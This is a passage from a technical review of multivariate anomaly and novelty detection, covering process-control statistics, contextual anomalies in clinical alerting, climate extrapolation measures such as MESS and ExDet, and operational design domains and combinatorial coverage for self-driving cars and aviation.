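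Kernel methods replace the raw readings with measures of similarity to the training states, so a surface that is flat in the new features can be curved in the original ones. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) tests such a method on the Tennessee Eastman process, and *Probabilistic multivariate statistical process control via kernel parameter uncertainty propagation* (2026) extends the approach to account for uncertainty in the kernel's settings.

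*High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) ran ten copies of the simulated plant together and introduced each fault into only one of them. PCA detected none of the faults, while methods that fit a curved surface to the data did better. The data for every method included the nine healthy copies, so the extra measurements alone can't explain PCA's failure.

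Neural versions usually apply T² to an autoencoder's hidden units and Q to its reconstruction error. In Zhang's study, a plain autoencoder detected 69 per cent of faulty time points on average, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8 per cent, and the best network detected 82 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 5.9 per cent. The linear method that Rato and Reis published in 2013 detected 84 per cent with its limit set for 1 per cent false alarms. The two studies may have used different data files, but on this benchmark, modelling how readings depend on earlier ones seems to matter at least as much as modelling nonlinear relationships.

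## Studies of records that are unusual only in context

T² and Q treat all readings alike. Often, though, some features only describe the circumstances, and the detector should check whether the other features fit them. Li and van Leeuwen (2023), in *Explainable Contextual Anomaly Detection using Quantile Regression Forests*, give the example of forest fire detection. An unusual latitude is not a sign of fire, but the detector needs the latitude because the normal temperature may differ between regions.

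These studies divide the features into contextual features, which define the circumstances, and behavioural features, which the detector checks against that context. A record whose behavioural values are unusual for its context is called a contextual or conditional anomaly.

### A rare context with an ordinary response

For a context x and a behaviour y, the joint probability is a product:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

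A record can be jointly rare because its context is rare, because its behaviour is unusual for that context, or both. *Dependency-based Anomaly Detection* (2020) illustrates this by adding two invented people to a dataset of the heights and weights of 452 people. Both weigh 100 kg, but one is 162 cm tall and the other 200 cm. The tall person is far from everyone else in the data, so a distance-based detector may flag both. However, only the short person is obese, with a weight that is unusual for their height.

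In the speed and gap example, the squared Mahalanobis distance splits the same way, into the 4 and 76 given earlier for (2, −2).

| State | Speed alone | Gap given speed | D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| (2, −2) | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| (4, 4) | 16 | 0.8 | 16.8 |

The full distances of (1, −1) and (4, 4) are similar, and both exceed the 97.5 per cent cutoff of 7.4. But (4, 4) is a car at record speed with about the gap one would expect. With speed as the context, only the gap term counts. This term exceeds its 97.5 per cent cutoff of 5.0 for (1, −1) and (2, −2), but not for (4, 4).

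In hospitals, ordinary anomaly detection is biased towards patients with rare diseases or rare combinations of symptoms, according to *Outlier-based clinical monitoring and alerting*, a University of Pittsburgh project to detect treatment errors. The project instead looks for decisions that are unusual for patients with similar conditions.

### The split depends on the order of the features

With more features, one can continue the split, predicting each feature from those before it:

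D² = D²(x₁) + D²(x₂ | x₁) + D²(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

Each term is the squared error of the prediction, divided by the variance the prediction leaves unexplained. Quality engineers call this the Mason–Young–Tracy decomposition, after the three statisticians who published it in the 1990s, and use it to trace a T² alarm to particular measurements.

The total is the same in any order, but the terms are not. For (2, −2), the symmetry hides this, since starting with the gap also gives 4 and 76. The three reactor temperatures with correlations of 0.9 show it better. For the readings (1, 1, −1), D² is 26.8:

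| Order of sensors | First term | Second term | Third term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 25.7 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1.0 | 19.0 | 6.8 |

Sensor 3 gets nearly all the blame in the first order, but sensor 1 gets most of it in the second, because sensor 1 is then the first reading that conflicts with an earlier one. Ten features have 3.6 million possible orders, although these contain only 5,120 different terms. Choosing a context partly settles which order to use, because the contextual features then come first and the detector ignores their terms.

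### Estimating what is normal for a context

The split above assumes a normal distribution. Song, Wu and colleagues (2007), in *Conditional Anomaly Detection*, proposed a more flexible model. Their concern was practical: if software reports too many unremarkable records, people stop using it. The model describes the contexts as a mixture of normal clusters and the behaviours as another mixture, and learns how often each context cluster i goes with each behaviour cluster j. The density of a behaviour in its context is then

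p(y | x) = Σᵢ P(i | x) Σⱼ P(j | i) fⱼ(y)

where fⱼ is the density of behaviour cluster j. Suppose speeds form a town cluster and a motorway cluster, and gaps form a short cluster and a long one. If short gaps make up one in a thousand motorway moments, a short gap at motorway speed gets a very low density, however common short gaps are in town. Li and van Leeuwen object that real features may not form normal clusters, and that the method is slow and handles only numerical features.

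Regression can find records that are unusual in context without clustering the data. ROCOD, a method from 2016, estimates each behavioural feature in two ways. It predicts the feature from the context with a single model fitted to all the data, and it averages the feature over records with similar contexts. A record's score is a weighted average of the errors of the two estimates.

Both predictions are averages, and an average can itself be an unusual value. Suppose that at a certain speed half the cars keep a gap near −1 and half keep a gap near 1. The average is 0, so a car with a gap of 0 has no prediction error, although no car in the data kept a gap like that at that speed.

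Li and van Leeuwen instead use quantile regression forests. These take the training values that end up in the same branch as the new record and use them to estimate conditional quantiles, such as the gap that 10 per cent of cars at this speed stay below, whereas an ordinary regression forest only averages them. The score is high where neighbouring quantiles are far apart, because training values are sparse there. In the example, the quantiles would bunch around −1 and 1 and leave a wide interval around 0.

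Their detector scores each behavioural feature separately and adds up the results, which brings back the weakness of per-feature scores inside each context. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-CAD*, describe a plant where the pressure and the temperature are each typical for the current operating mode but their combination is not. Their method learns how the behavioural features vary together:

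1. Mix the behavioural values b with random noise z to get (1 − t)z + tb, for a random t between 0 and 1.
2. Train a neural network to predict b − z from this mixture, t and the context.
3. Score a new record by its average prediction error over 256 such mixtures.

The method scales each feature's error by that feature's median absolute deviation and caps the result at 10, so that no single feature can dominate. On 20 data sets, it had the best average rank by ROC-AUC against 13 other methods.

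### Predicting every feature from the others

Sometimes nobody knows which features are the context. A detector can then treat each feature in turn as the behaviour and the rest as its context. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-based anomaly detection*, the journal version of the study with the heights and weights, build a general framework for this, called DepAD:

1. For each feature, select the other features that help to predict it.
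2. Train a model that predicts the feature from those selected.
3. Standardise the prediction errors and combine them into one score.

The researchers tried 125 variants on 32 public data sets. In the preprint, the best variants had an average ROC-AUC of 0.85. Regression trees predicted better than linear models, and selecting few features improved the results. The most successful selection methods looked only for direct relations, leaving out features that add no information once the others are known.

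Lu and colleagues report that DepAD consistently outperformed twelve existing detectors, but the preprint's test results, given for nine of them, are less clear-cut. Two DepAD variants had significantly better ROC-AUC than seven of the nine. Against the isolation forest, they fell just short of significance (p = 0.06 and 0.07). Against a nearest-neighbour score, the p-values were 0.85 and 0.89. The test was only for whether DepAD was better, so values this high mean the results slightly favoured the nearest-neighbour score. The researchers see an advantage for DepAD on data with more than 31 features, but the p-value there was still 0.66.

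They also picked the two variants after seeing how all 125 performed on the same data, which favours DepAD. As in other public benchmarks, the anomalies were mostly minority classes from classification datasets, so the results are weak evidence about detecting unusual combinations.

Another experiment used artificial data with 107 related features. Anomalies were made by shifting a tenth of the features by half their observed range and keeping the results within that range, so a range check would pass all of them. But this doesn't isolate dependency either. With 5,000 normally distributed values, half the range is about 3.7 standard deviations. If the shifted values wrap around at the end of the range, those that began within one standard deviation of the mean end up at least 2.7 standard deviations from it, where a per-feature tail score could find many of them.

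A data set of 101 animals gives a clearer example of what such a detector can find. The scorpion, the platypus and the sea snake scored highest. Many animals in the data set lay eggs and many give milk, but only the platypus does both. The scorpion is the only one with a tail and no backbone. Each of these values also occurs in other animals, so a range check on each feature would accept both the platypus and the scorpion.

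The platypus scored high for laying eggs, given that it produces milk, and for producing milk, given that it lays eggs. One broken relation therefore counts twice, and the scores don't show which of the two features is the odd one. DepAD also misses anomalies that affect only features unrelated to any others. Lu and colleagues suggest adding a distance-based detector to catch these.

### Treatment decisions that are unusual for the patient

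The best evidence that conditional anomalies matter in practice comes from hospitals. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2013) used the records of 4,486 heart surgery patients, training models on 2,878 patients from 2002 to 2004 and testing them on 1,608 from 2005 and 2006.

The context x was the patient's state at eight each morning, and the behaviour y was a decision over the next 24 hours, such as whether to order a blood test or give a drug. For each possible decision, a model estimated how likely it was given the patient's state. The anomaly score was

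1 − P(y | x)

If 97 per cent of comparable patients received potassium and this patient did not, the score would be 0.97. A decision raised an alert only if it also looked unusual given the patient's state the next morning.

Fifteen physicians reviewed 222 alerts, three to each alert. An alert counted as useful if at least two of its three reviewers thought so.

| Type of alert | Alerts | Useful | Share |
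|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test not ordered | 101 | 67 | 66% |
| Drug continued unexpectedly | 66 | 32 | 48% |
| Drug not given | 55 | 22 | 40% |
| All | 222 | 121 | 55% |

A majority would also have acted on 114 of the alerts. One useful alert concerned a patient who had taken a thyroid drug before surgery. The hospital had ordered the drug for one week, but the patient stayed longer and nobody renewed the order. A day without the drug would look normal for many patients in the hospital, but not for one who had been taking it.

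The share of alerts that were useful rose from 25 per cent in the lowest band of anomaly scores to 66 per cent in the highest. However, the score ranked a useful alert above a useless one only 64 per cent of the time.

The 55 per cent applies only to this selection of alerts. Hauskrecht and colleagues first dropped the models that predicted decisions poorly, keeping 59 per cent of the models for missing laboratory tests. From 4,870 candidate alerts, they then deliberately chose more of the high-scoring ones for review. Among the 123 reviewed alerts outside the top band, 45 per cent were useful.

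Whether an alert was useful was partly a matter of opinion. Two reviewers of the same alerts agreed 59 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had tossed coins. Taking the majority verdict of three reviewers reduces the effect of one eccentric reviewer but does not make the verdict objective.

A review like this can show that unusual decisions are often worth a second look. But because the physicians reviewed only decisions the system had flagged, we don't know how many errors it misses, or how often they would have found something to improve in randomly chosen decisions. If most doctors made the same mistake between 2002 and 2004, the models would have learned it as normal.

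Later work by the same group found similar rates. *Data driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, which used a database of 24,658 admissions, reports that intensive-care physicians judged 52 per cent of 400 alerts correct. An earlier study, *Evidence-based Anomaly Detection in Clinical Domains*, looked for unusual decisions about whether to admit pneumonia patients to hospital, and also measured how many the method missed. At one setting, half the flagged decisions were truly unusual, and the method found 53 per cent of all the unusual ones.

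A randomised trial in Pittsburgh intensive-care units is now testing whether such alerts change treatment. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Real-time NOMA Evaluation* describes a planned enrolment of 3,000 patients, with a clinician screening the alerts before anyone contacts the treating team. Syfrah (2025), a copy of the trial's registry entry, reports that an average of 30 alerts are reviewed per unit per day, of which about five reach the team. The main outcome compares how often staff take the relevant action when an alert is revealed with how often they take it when the alert is hidden. This supplies the comparison that the expert reviews lacked, although a change in treatment need not benefit the patient. The trial began in June 2025 and is due to finish in June 2027.

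### Choosing the context

A detector that leaves out part of the context can raise false alarms. One of the hospital alerts recommended continuing heparin, which prevents blood clots, two days after surgery. The patient was bleeding and had gone back to the operating theatre, but this was recorded only in written notes that the system could not read. The decision not to continue heparin was right, although it was unusual given the data available to the model.

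Treating too many features as context can hide anomalies. If a detector judges brake pressure given both speed and gap, it never checks whether the speed and the gap fit each other. It would miss the fast, close car as long as the brake pressure was normal for that speed and gap.

A detailed context also leaves fewer comparable records. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 contexts, so a log of 1,000 records has about one record per context on average. Hauskrecht and colleagues had 778 groups of features, one for each test, drug or type of procedure, and limited each model to at most 15 groups. They also excluded any test, drug or procedure used in fewer than 20 patients, so the system could not evaluate the rarest treatments.

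### Contexts with few examples

Even with a single contextual feature, some ranges of its values contain few records. In a thousand moments of the speed and gap example, about 197 have a speed within 0.25 of the average, about 28 have a speed within 0.25 of 2, and probably none have a speed near 4. Twenty-eight moments are too few to estimate the gap that only 1 per cent of cars would fall below without also using data from other speeds.

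Methods differ in how they use data from other speeds. Linear regression extends the trend and predicts a gap of 3.6 at a speed of 4, so it accepts (4, 4). A regression tree whose last branch holds all speeds above 2 predicts the average gap in that branch, about 2.1, so it would place (4, 4) about 3.5 standard deviations too high and probably flag it. Linear regression is right here because the true relation is a straight line, but the data contain nothing near a speed of 4 that could confirm this.

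A conditional score is therefore least reliable where the context itself is new. One remedy is to score the context too. *AD-MERCS* (2023), a detector built from decision trees, distinguishes records that break the pattern of a normal context from records whose context is anomalous. The second kind of alarm would cover the car at record speed, where the gap looks right but the controller has never driven that fast.

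## Ecological studies of new climates and new climate combinations

Ecologists often have to predict where a species could live under conditions their data do not cover. They fit a species distribution model to recorded sightings and a few climate variables, then apply it to another continent, to see where an invader could spread, or to the climate expected decades from now. A future summer hotter than any in the data is marginal novelty. A hot, dry place is joint novelty if all the hot places in the data were wet.

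Elith, Kearney and Phillips (2010), in *The art of modelling range-shifting species*, studied the cane toad, which has been spreading across Australia since its introduction in 1935. They used eight climate variables and records from 1,183 sites with toads and 451 without. Four types of model gave similar maps for today's climate, with correlations above 0.9 between types when all of them compared the toad sites with the same random sample of Australian climates. For a climate 2.8 to 5.4 °C warmer, the maps differed widely. Nobody can check a map of the future against sightings, so Elith and colleagues wanted at least to mark the places where the models had no data.

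### The MESS map

Their tool is the multivariate environmental similarity surface, or MESS. It compares each site with a set of reference sites, usually the ones used to train the model. Let p be the site's value for one climate variable, min and max the lowest and highest reference values, and f the percentage of reference sites with a value no higher than p. In *Calculate Multivariate Environmental Similarity*, a software version of the method, the similarity for that variable is

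- 100 × (p − min) / (max − min) if f is 0
- 2f if f is above 0 and at most 50
- 2 × (100 − f) if f is above 50 and below 100
- 100 × (max − p) / (max − min) if f is 100

The MESS value is the lowest similarity among all the variables. A site at the median of every variable scores 100, and a site with any variable out of range scores below zero. A second map shows which variable has the lowest similarity at each site.

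MESS is a per-variable range check with a graded score, despite the word "multivariate" in its name. Suppose temperature and rainfall have a correlation of 0.9 across the reference sites, as speed and gap did, so hot places tend to be wet. The hot, wet site (2, 2) and the hot, dry site (2, −2) both score 4.6.

Elith and colleagues themselves warn that MESS maps do not identify changed correlations, and that most models are unreliable where the correlations between important variables differ substantially from those in training. Several climate variables may together stand in for something unmeasured that affects the species directly, and this substitute can fail when the variables no longer vary together. In Australia, for example, the driest months fall in winter in the north and in summer in the south, so rainfall in the warmest quarter relates differently to annual rainfall in the two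 regions.

MESS is part of MaxEnt, a popular program for modelling species distributions, and Methods Blog's *10th Anniversary Volume 1* (2020) reports that ecologists have used MESS maps widely. Some now avoid them because MESS ignores correlations between variables. *Assessing climate niche similarity between persian fallow deer (Dama mesopotamica) areas* (2024) gives this as its reason for choosing a method that also measures the distance to the training data.

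### Separate scores for range and combination

Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, developed a tool called ExDet, short for extrapolation detection, which scores the two kinds of novelty separately. The formulas below follow Bouchet's *R/ExDet.R*, an implementation in the statistics language R. The first score, NT1, covers values out of range:

NT1 = Σᵢ min(0, (pᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ), (maxᵢ − pᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ))

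Each variable contributes zero if it is in range and a negative amount otherwise. According to the manual page for *r.exdet*, which implements the method in the free mapping software GRASS, NT1 adds up these amounts, whereas MESS keeps only the worst.

If NT1 is zero, the tool computes a second score from the Mahalanobis distance D to the reference mean:

NT2 = D²(p) / (largest D² of any reference site)

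A value up to 1 means the combination is no more unusual than the most unusual reference site, and a value above 1 marks a new combination. The table shows the scores for temperature and rainfall, each with a range of −3 to 3. It assumes a largest reference D² of 15, typical for a thousand normally distributed sites.

| Site (temperature, rainfall) | MESS | NT1 | NT2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
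| (1, −1) | 32 | 0 | 1.3 |
| (2, −2) | 4.6 | 0 | 5.3 |
| (4, 0) | −17 | −0.17 | not computed |
| (4, 4) | −17 | −0.33 | not computed |

MESS rates (1, −1) as much more familiar than (2, 2), while NT2 flags only (1, −1). The last two sites differ in NT1 but not in MESS. ExDet does not check combinations at sites that are already out of range, so the map shows a site with both kinds of novelty only as out of range.

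The tool also identifies the most influential variable. For a new combination, this is the variable whose removal reduces the distance by the largest percentage. When there are only two variables, they can tie. For example, removing either temperature or rainfall from (2, −2) lowers D² from 80 to 4.

Mesgaran and colleagues tried the tool on *Acacia cyclops*, an Australian shrub introduced to many other countries. Of the 10,785 points worldwide that lay within the reference range of every climate variable, 6,617 (61 per cent) had distorted correlations. This is good evidence that new combinations are common when a model from one region is applied worldwide, but it does not measure how wrong the model's predictions are at those points.

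New combinations are not always common. *Quo Vadis, Orthotrichum pulchellum* (2022) used ExDet on models of a moss spreading across Europe and, based on the maps, described the effect of new combinations as negligible. Those models were applied only within Europe, which may explain why the effect was so small.

The cutoff of 1 is fragile because it depends on a single reference site. If one faulty record placed a site at (2, −2) among a thousand normal ones, the largest D² would rise from about 15 to about 74, and ExDet would accept nearly every hot, dry site up to that point. Dividing by a high percentile of the reference distances would be safer. The covariance matrix is easier to estimate here than with neural-network features, because climate maps provide thousands of sites and the models use few variables, although neighbouring sites have nearly identical climates.

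Before transferring models between populations of one shrub species, *Intraspecific Niche Evolution in a Drought Deciduous Shrub* (2026) used ExDet to find where each model would have to extrapolate. The paper describes sites with a score of zero as matching the reference conditions. According to GRASS, however, any score from 0 to 1 counts as similar, and only a site exactly at the reference mean would have an NT2 of zero.

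*dsmextra*, the software package that contains Bouchet's code, combines ExDet with the percentage of training data near each site. Its example is a model of spotted dolphins in the Gulf of Mexico.

### Correlation shift in 31 mammals

Feng, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Collinearity in ecological niche modeling*, used field records to test whether predictions are worse when correlations change. The records covered 22 carnivore species from North America and nine marsupial species from Australia. For each species, they divided the sightings into four groups, trained MaxEnt on three and tested it on the fourth. In one version the groups were spread over the same area, and in the other each group came from a separate block of land, so the model had to predict for a new region.

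For each model, they drew up to four of 19 climate variables at random. Half the time they accepted only variables with correlations below 0.7, a common rule in ecology. With ten repeats, this gave 4,928 models. They measured correlation shift as the average absolute difference between the correlations in the training and test regions. They measured environmental novelty as the average distance of the test region's sites from the training mean.

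Moving to a new region lowered the model's ROC-AUC by 0.05, from about 0.69, and the share of known sightings it predicted by 0.08, from about 0.90. Correlation shift and environmental novelty were each associated with worse performance, even when the analysis included both. The effects were statistically clear but small. An increase of one standard deviation in either measure was associated with a drop of about 0.01 in ROC-AUC and 0.03 in the share of sightings predicted.

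Leaving out highly correlated variables made no difference to performance. Feng and colleagues explain that the strength of a correlation in the training data does not determine how much that correlation will change elsewhere. They add that replacing the variables with principal components would not solve the problem either, because the components are calculated from the training correlations.

This evidence is about whole regions, not single sites. Two regions can have different correlations even if most of their sites have familiar combinations. Regions with different climates may also differ in predators, competitors or the quality of the records, and the study could not separate the effects of these differences from the effect of correlation shift. Correlation shift and distance were only weakly related in the transferred models, which makes it less likely that correlation shift was merely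 a proxy for distance.

### A simulation with known answers

A simulation avoids these other differences. Chen, Liang and Feng, in *Quantifying uncertainties of ecological forecasting under climate change*, generated three predictors and a response from formulas they chose. The simplest was

Y = 25 + 2X₁ + 1.5X₂ − 3X₃ + noise

where the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. Two other formulas added a squared term, and one of these also included a product of two predictors. The experiment varied five things:

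- the formula (three)
- the training correlations between predictors (low, medium or high, with the high set at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7)
- the correlation between X₁ and X₂ in the test data (19 values from −0.9 to 0.9)
- the novelty of one predictor, which they increased by 0 to 6 times its training range (seven levels)
- the model (linear regression or a random forest)

This made 2,394 set-ups, each with 1,000 training points and 1,000 repeats. Prediction errors doubled when one predictor moved by 0.4 of its range, or when the correlation changed by more than 0.9. Novelty in the predictor generally had a larger effect than novelty in the correlation.

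Linear regression tolerated more novelty than the random forest. With low or medium training correlations, its errors less than doubled up to a novelty of 0.6, however the correlation changed. The random forest's limit was 0.3. With high training correlations, the limits fell to 0.4 for linear regression and 0.2 for the random forest. But linear regression had an advantage because Chen and colleagues gave it the right terms, which an ecologist with field data rarely knows.

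The "novelty" treatment also creates joint novelty, especially when the training correlations are high, so the result does not show that joint novelty matters less than marginal novelty. Moving one predictor by 0.4 of its range shifts it by about 2.6 standard deviations, but only about a quarter of the points then exceed the old maximum. Many of the others are in range on every predictor but no longer follow the training correlations.

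A doubled error can also be very small. For the simplest formula and high training correlations, regression theory gives a typical error, measured against the noise-free response, of about 0.03 when the test data resemble the training data. If the correlation changes from 0.9 to −0.9, the error rises to about 0.07, still much less than the noise of 0.5. The threshold of 0.9 is a guide to relative error, so an ecologist would need to know the starting error to judge whether the prediction was still useful.

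### Distance to the nearest training site

ExDet measures distance from the mean, so it accepts holes in the training data. A newer measure called Shape uses the nearest training site instead:

Shape(p) = 100 × (smallest Mahalanobis distance from p to a training site) / A

Here A is the average Mahalanobis distance of the training sites from their mean. In the temperature and rainfall example with a thousand sites, (2, 2) typically scores about 9 and (2, −2) about 460. The empty centre of a ring of training sites scores 100, but its NT2 is zero.

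Shape's developers compared it with MESS, ExDet and three other measures on 760 virtual species, whose preferred climates they knew exactly. They fitted six types of model to each species and predicted how suitable each of 584,521 cells covering the world's land was for it. They then set the prediction to zero wherever the climate was too novel according to a given measure. This cut the typical error from 0.248 to 0.119 on a suitability scale of 0 to 1, averaged over all the measures.

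MESS and ExDet reduced the error by similar amounts, so checking combinations added little beyond the range check. Shape did as well or better, depending on its threshold. Low thresholds worked best for species with narrow climate preferences, and higher ones worked best for species that tolerate a wide range of climates.

The test favours setting predictions to zero in new climates, because most of the world is unsuitable for most species, so zero is often correct. The same rule would score worse for a species that could thrive in a new climate. Shape also had an advantage over the other measures because its developers tried many thresholds and knew the true answers, while most of the others used one fixed cutoff. An ecologist studying a real species would have to choose the threshold without knowing the answers.

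### Models that still work in a new climate

The cane toad study shows how much predictions in a new climate can depend on the model. Elith and colleagues compared their maps with maps from a separate model built from the toad's physiology, without sightings. The table gives results for two versions of MaxEnt trained on the same data. The smoother version left out fine detail in the relation between toads and climate.

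| MaxEnt version | ROC-AUC on held-out current data | Correlation with physiological model, warmer climate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Smoother | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The standard version did slightly better on current data and much worse in the warmer climate. The data contained no toads from one hot, humid part of northern Australia, probably because nobody had surveyed it. The standard version therefore treated such heat as unsuitable and repeated this error in its predictions for the warmer climate, while the smoother one did not. A novelty score based only on climate would be the same for both versions.

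The physiological model predicts the toad's current range well, but its predictions about the future could still be wrong. Elith and colleagues also warn against too much smoothing, because a model that predicts toads at any temperature, however high, is clearly wrong. They recommend checking the fitted relations against what biologists know about the animal, particularly in places marked on a novelty map.

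## Driving and aviation standards that list conditions one by one

The makers of a self-driving car have to state the conditions it can handle before they put it on the road. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain (ODD). Standards bodies have published lists of what an ODD should contain, but developers mostly have to identify for themselves which listed conditions are dangerous together.

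### How engineers write an ODD

The most widely used definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. Torens, Gupta and colleagues quote it in full in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*. The standard defines an ODD as the set of operating conditions in which a system is "specifically designed to function". The definition mentions restrictions on environment, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features, but not relations between these conditions.

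The British Standards Institution (BSI) turned the idea into a detailed list. BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), also known as PAS 1883, has three headings: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, which include traffic and the car itself. Each heading has attributes, and the developer states which values of each attribute the car can handle. Some examples are:

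| Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Road type | Motorway, A-road, B-road, minor road, parking |
| Temporary structures | Detours, road works, refuse collection |
| Rainfall | Five bands, from light (below 2.5 mm/h) to cloudburst (above 100 mm/h) |
| Wind | Thirteen bands, from calm to hurricane force |
| Light | Day, night or low light, with clear or cloudy sky |
| Traffic | Density, types of road user, special vehicles such as police cars |
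| Car's own speed | A number |

A car that compares each attribute with its permitted values performs a range check. The ODD is then a bounding box, with some sides given as lists of categories instead of numerical ranges.

### Permitted values and the relations between them

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, distinguish the taxonomy of an operational design domain (ODD), which lists the parameters and their ranges, from its ontology, which describes how the parameters depend on each other. For example, a car's tightest possible turn depends on its speed. They note that the ranges can be quite obvious, but the relations are almost impossible to define in advance if they depend on something as complex as the weather.

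PAS 1883 allows developers to state such relations but does not require them to. BSI gives the example of a car with a maximum speed of 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain. It also advises developers to consider the combined effect of weather conditions, such as heavy rain with a strong breeze. According to an annex, a table of attributes may fail to capture dependencies. If a car can use motorways only in dry weather, a table has no obvious place to record this, but a written definition can include the exception "In rainfall we do not allow [motorways]."

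Writing the ODD as text helps only if someone adds the exceptions. The annex also reproduces the ODD of the Capri project, which held an off-road trial at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The text permits wind of up to 15 m/s, rain of up to 10 mm/h, light or moderate snow, and operation at night. It lists no exceptions, so read literally it permits all of these at once. On BSI's scales, that would be a near gale with heavy rain and snow in the dark. The staff would presumably have stopped the trial well before then, but the written ODD did not require them to.

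ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), a draft of the international standard ISO 34503, has almost the same sentence about dependent attributes as PAS 1883, but with "shall" in place of "may", so developers must define the relationship in a prescribed format. Under the draft, an ODD that permits rain without further detail includes every intensity of rain, so a developer whose car can handle only light rain must specify this.

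ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the published version, has one clause on conditional permissions and another on expressing relationships between attributes, so developers can write down any dependency they know about. But ISO acknowledges that no practical definition of an operational design domain (ODD) will cover everything a car may encounter, and says cars should have fallback manoeuvres for when they leave their ODD. The standard does not cover how the car should monitor the attributes.

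BSI withdrew the 2020 version of PAS 1883 in March 2025. Its replacement, BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), is a guide to applying ISO 34503, with more examples and more detail on how to phrase an ODD.

### From separate ranges to separate alarms

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes dependencies between parameters in its definition of an operational design domain (ODD), stating that the range of one parameter "could depend on the value or range of another parameter". Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) quote this definition in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* and apply the ODD concept in flight tests. They flew a drone in place of an air taxi and used a neural network to search camera images for people on the landing site.

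Their ODD nevertheless consists of separate limits: an altitude of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of 0 to 10 m/s, a camera angle within 10 degrees of its normal position, and a permitted area. They explain that people look too small from high up and that high speed can blur the image, but blur also depends on altitude. At 10 m/s, the ground moves across a downward-facing camera's view 2.5 times as fast at 20 metres as at 50 metres. The ODD permits both, and a range check does not show that one is harder for the network. They also compare each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges with those of the training images, again one measure at a time.

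The paper that quotes the SAE definition describes software that converts an ODD into a monitor for use in flight, with a separate alarm for each upper or lower limit. Torens and colleagues also describe an ODD language with logical conditions, in which "light rain" can mean both small drops and a low rate of rainfall. A developer could therefore build joint conditions into a monitor, but only those that someone has thought to write down.

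### Testing all pairs or triples of values

Engineers who cannot list every dangerous combination in advance can still test small combinations systematically. Suppose an ODD has 20 attributes with four permitted values each. The number of combinations of t values is the number of ways to choose t attributes, multiplied by 4ᵗ:

| Values combined | Groups of attributes | Combinations per group | Total |
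|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| 2 | 190 | 16 | 3,040 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 64 | 72,960 |
| 20 | 1 | 4²⁰ | about 1.1 trillion |

Each test fixes all 20 attributes, so it covers 190 pairs and 1,140 triples at once. Four tests are enough to include every single value. For pairs, suppose the engineers pick the tests at random. Any given pair of values has a 1 in 16 chance of appearing in each test, so after N tests the expected number of missing pairs is

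3,040 × (15/16)ᴺ

The average number of missing pairs falls below 1 at N = 125, so at least one set of 125 tests must miss none. By the same argument, 712 tests are enough to cover all triples. Carefully designed sets are smaller still, so covering pairs or triples is practical even though covering all 1.1 trillion full combinations is not.

The best-known evidence that small combinations matter most comes from a 2004 publication by Richard Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two colleagues. They reported how many conditions had to coincide to trigger known software failures. The table shows the percentage of failures that needed no more than the given number of conditions.

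| Software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Tests of single values could have missed 71 per cent of the browser failures. Tests of every combination of three values would have included the trigger for 95 per cent of them. No failure in any of the four groups needed more than six conditions.

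It is doubtful that these figures apply to a self-driving car. In conventional software, a programmer writes explicit branches, few of which depend on many conditions at once. A neural network mixes all its inputs, so there is no similar reason to expect a limit of six. The counts also include only failures that someone noticed and diagnosed, and a failure that needs ten unusual conditions may never have occurred.

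### Combinations missing from the training data

The same idea can be used to compare training data with a new environment. Erin Lanus, Laura Freeman, Richard Kuhn and Raghu Kacker proposed such a measure in 2021. Let S be the set of t-value combinations in the training data and T the set in the new environment. The missing share is

|T \ S| / |T|

where T \ S contains the combinations that occur in the new environment but not in training.

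We can divide standardised speed and gap into four bins each, with cuts at −1, 0 and 1. If their correlation is 0.9, a log of a thousand moments will contain all eight single bins but will typically lack about four of the 16 pairs. The highest speed bin with the smallest gap bin, and the lowest speed bin with the largest gap bin, are almost certain to be missing. Each of the four pairs next to them has about an even chance of being missing.

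Suppose a new drive visits 12 familiar pairs and also contains the fast, close car at (2, −2). The share missing from the log is 0 for single values and 1/13 for pairs, so the pair measure catches a combination that a range check misses. It would count any other missing pair the same way, including one absent from the log only by chance, and it treats a pair as covered after a single visit.

### Every cell of a collision-avoidance grid

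Aircraft collision avoidance has few enough parameters that engineers can try to cover every full combination of values. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) attempted this at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. EASA expects test data to cover the whole ODD, but no established method existed for demonstrating that coverage.

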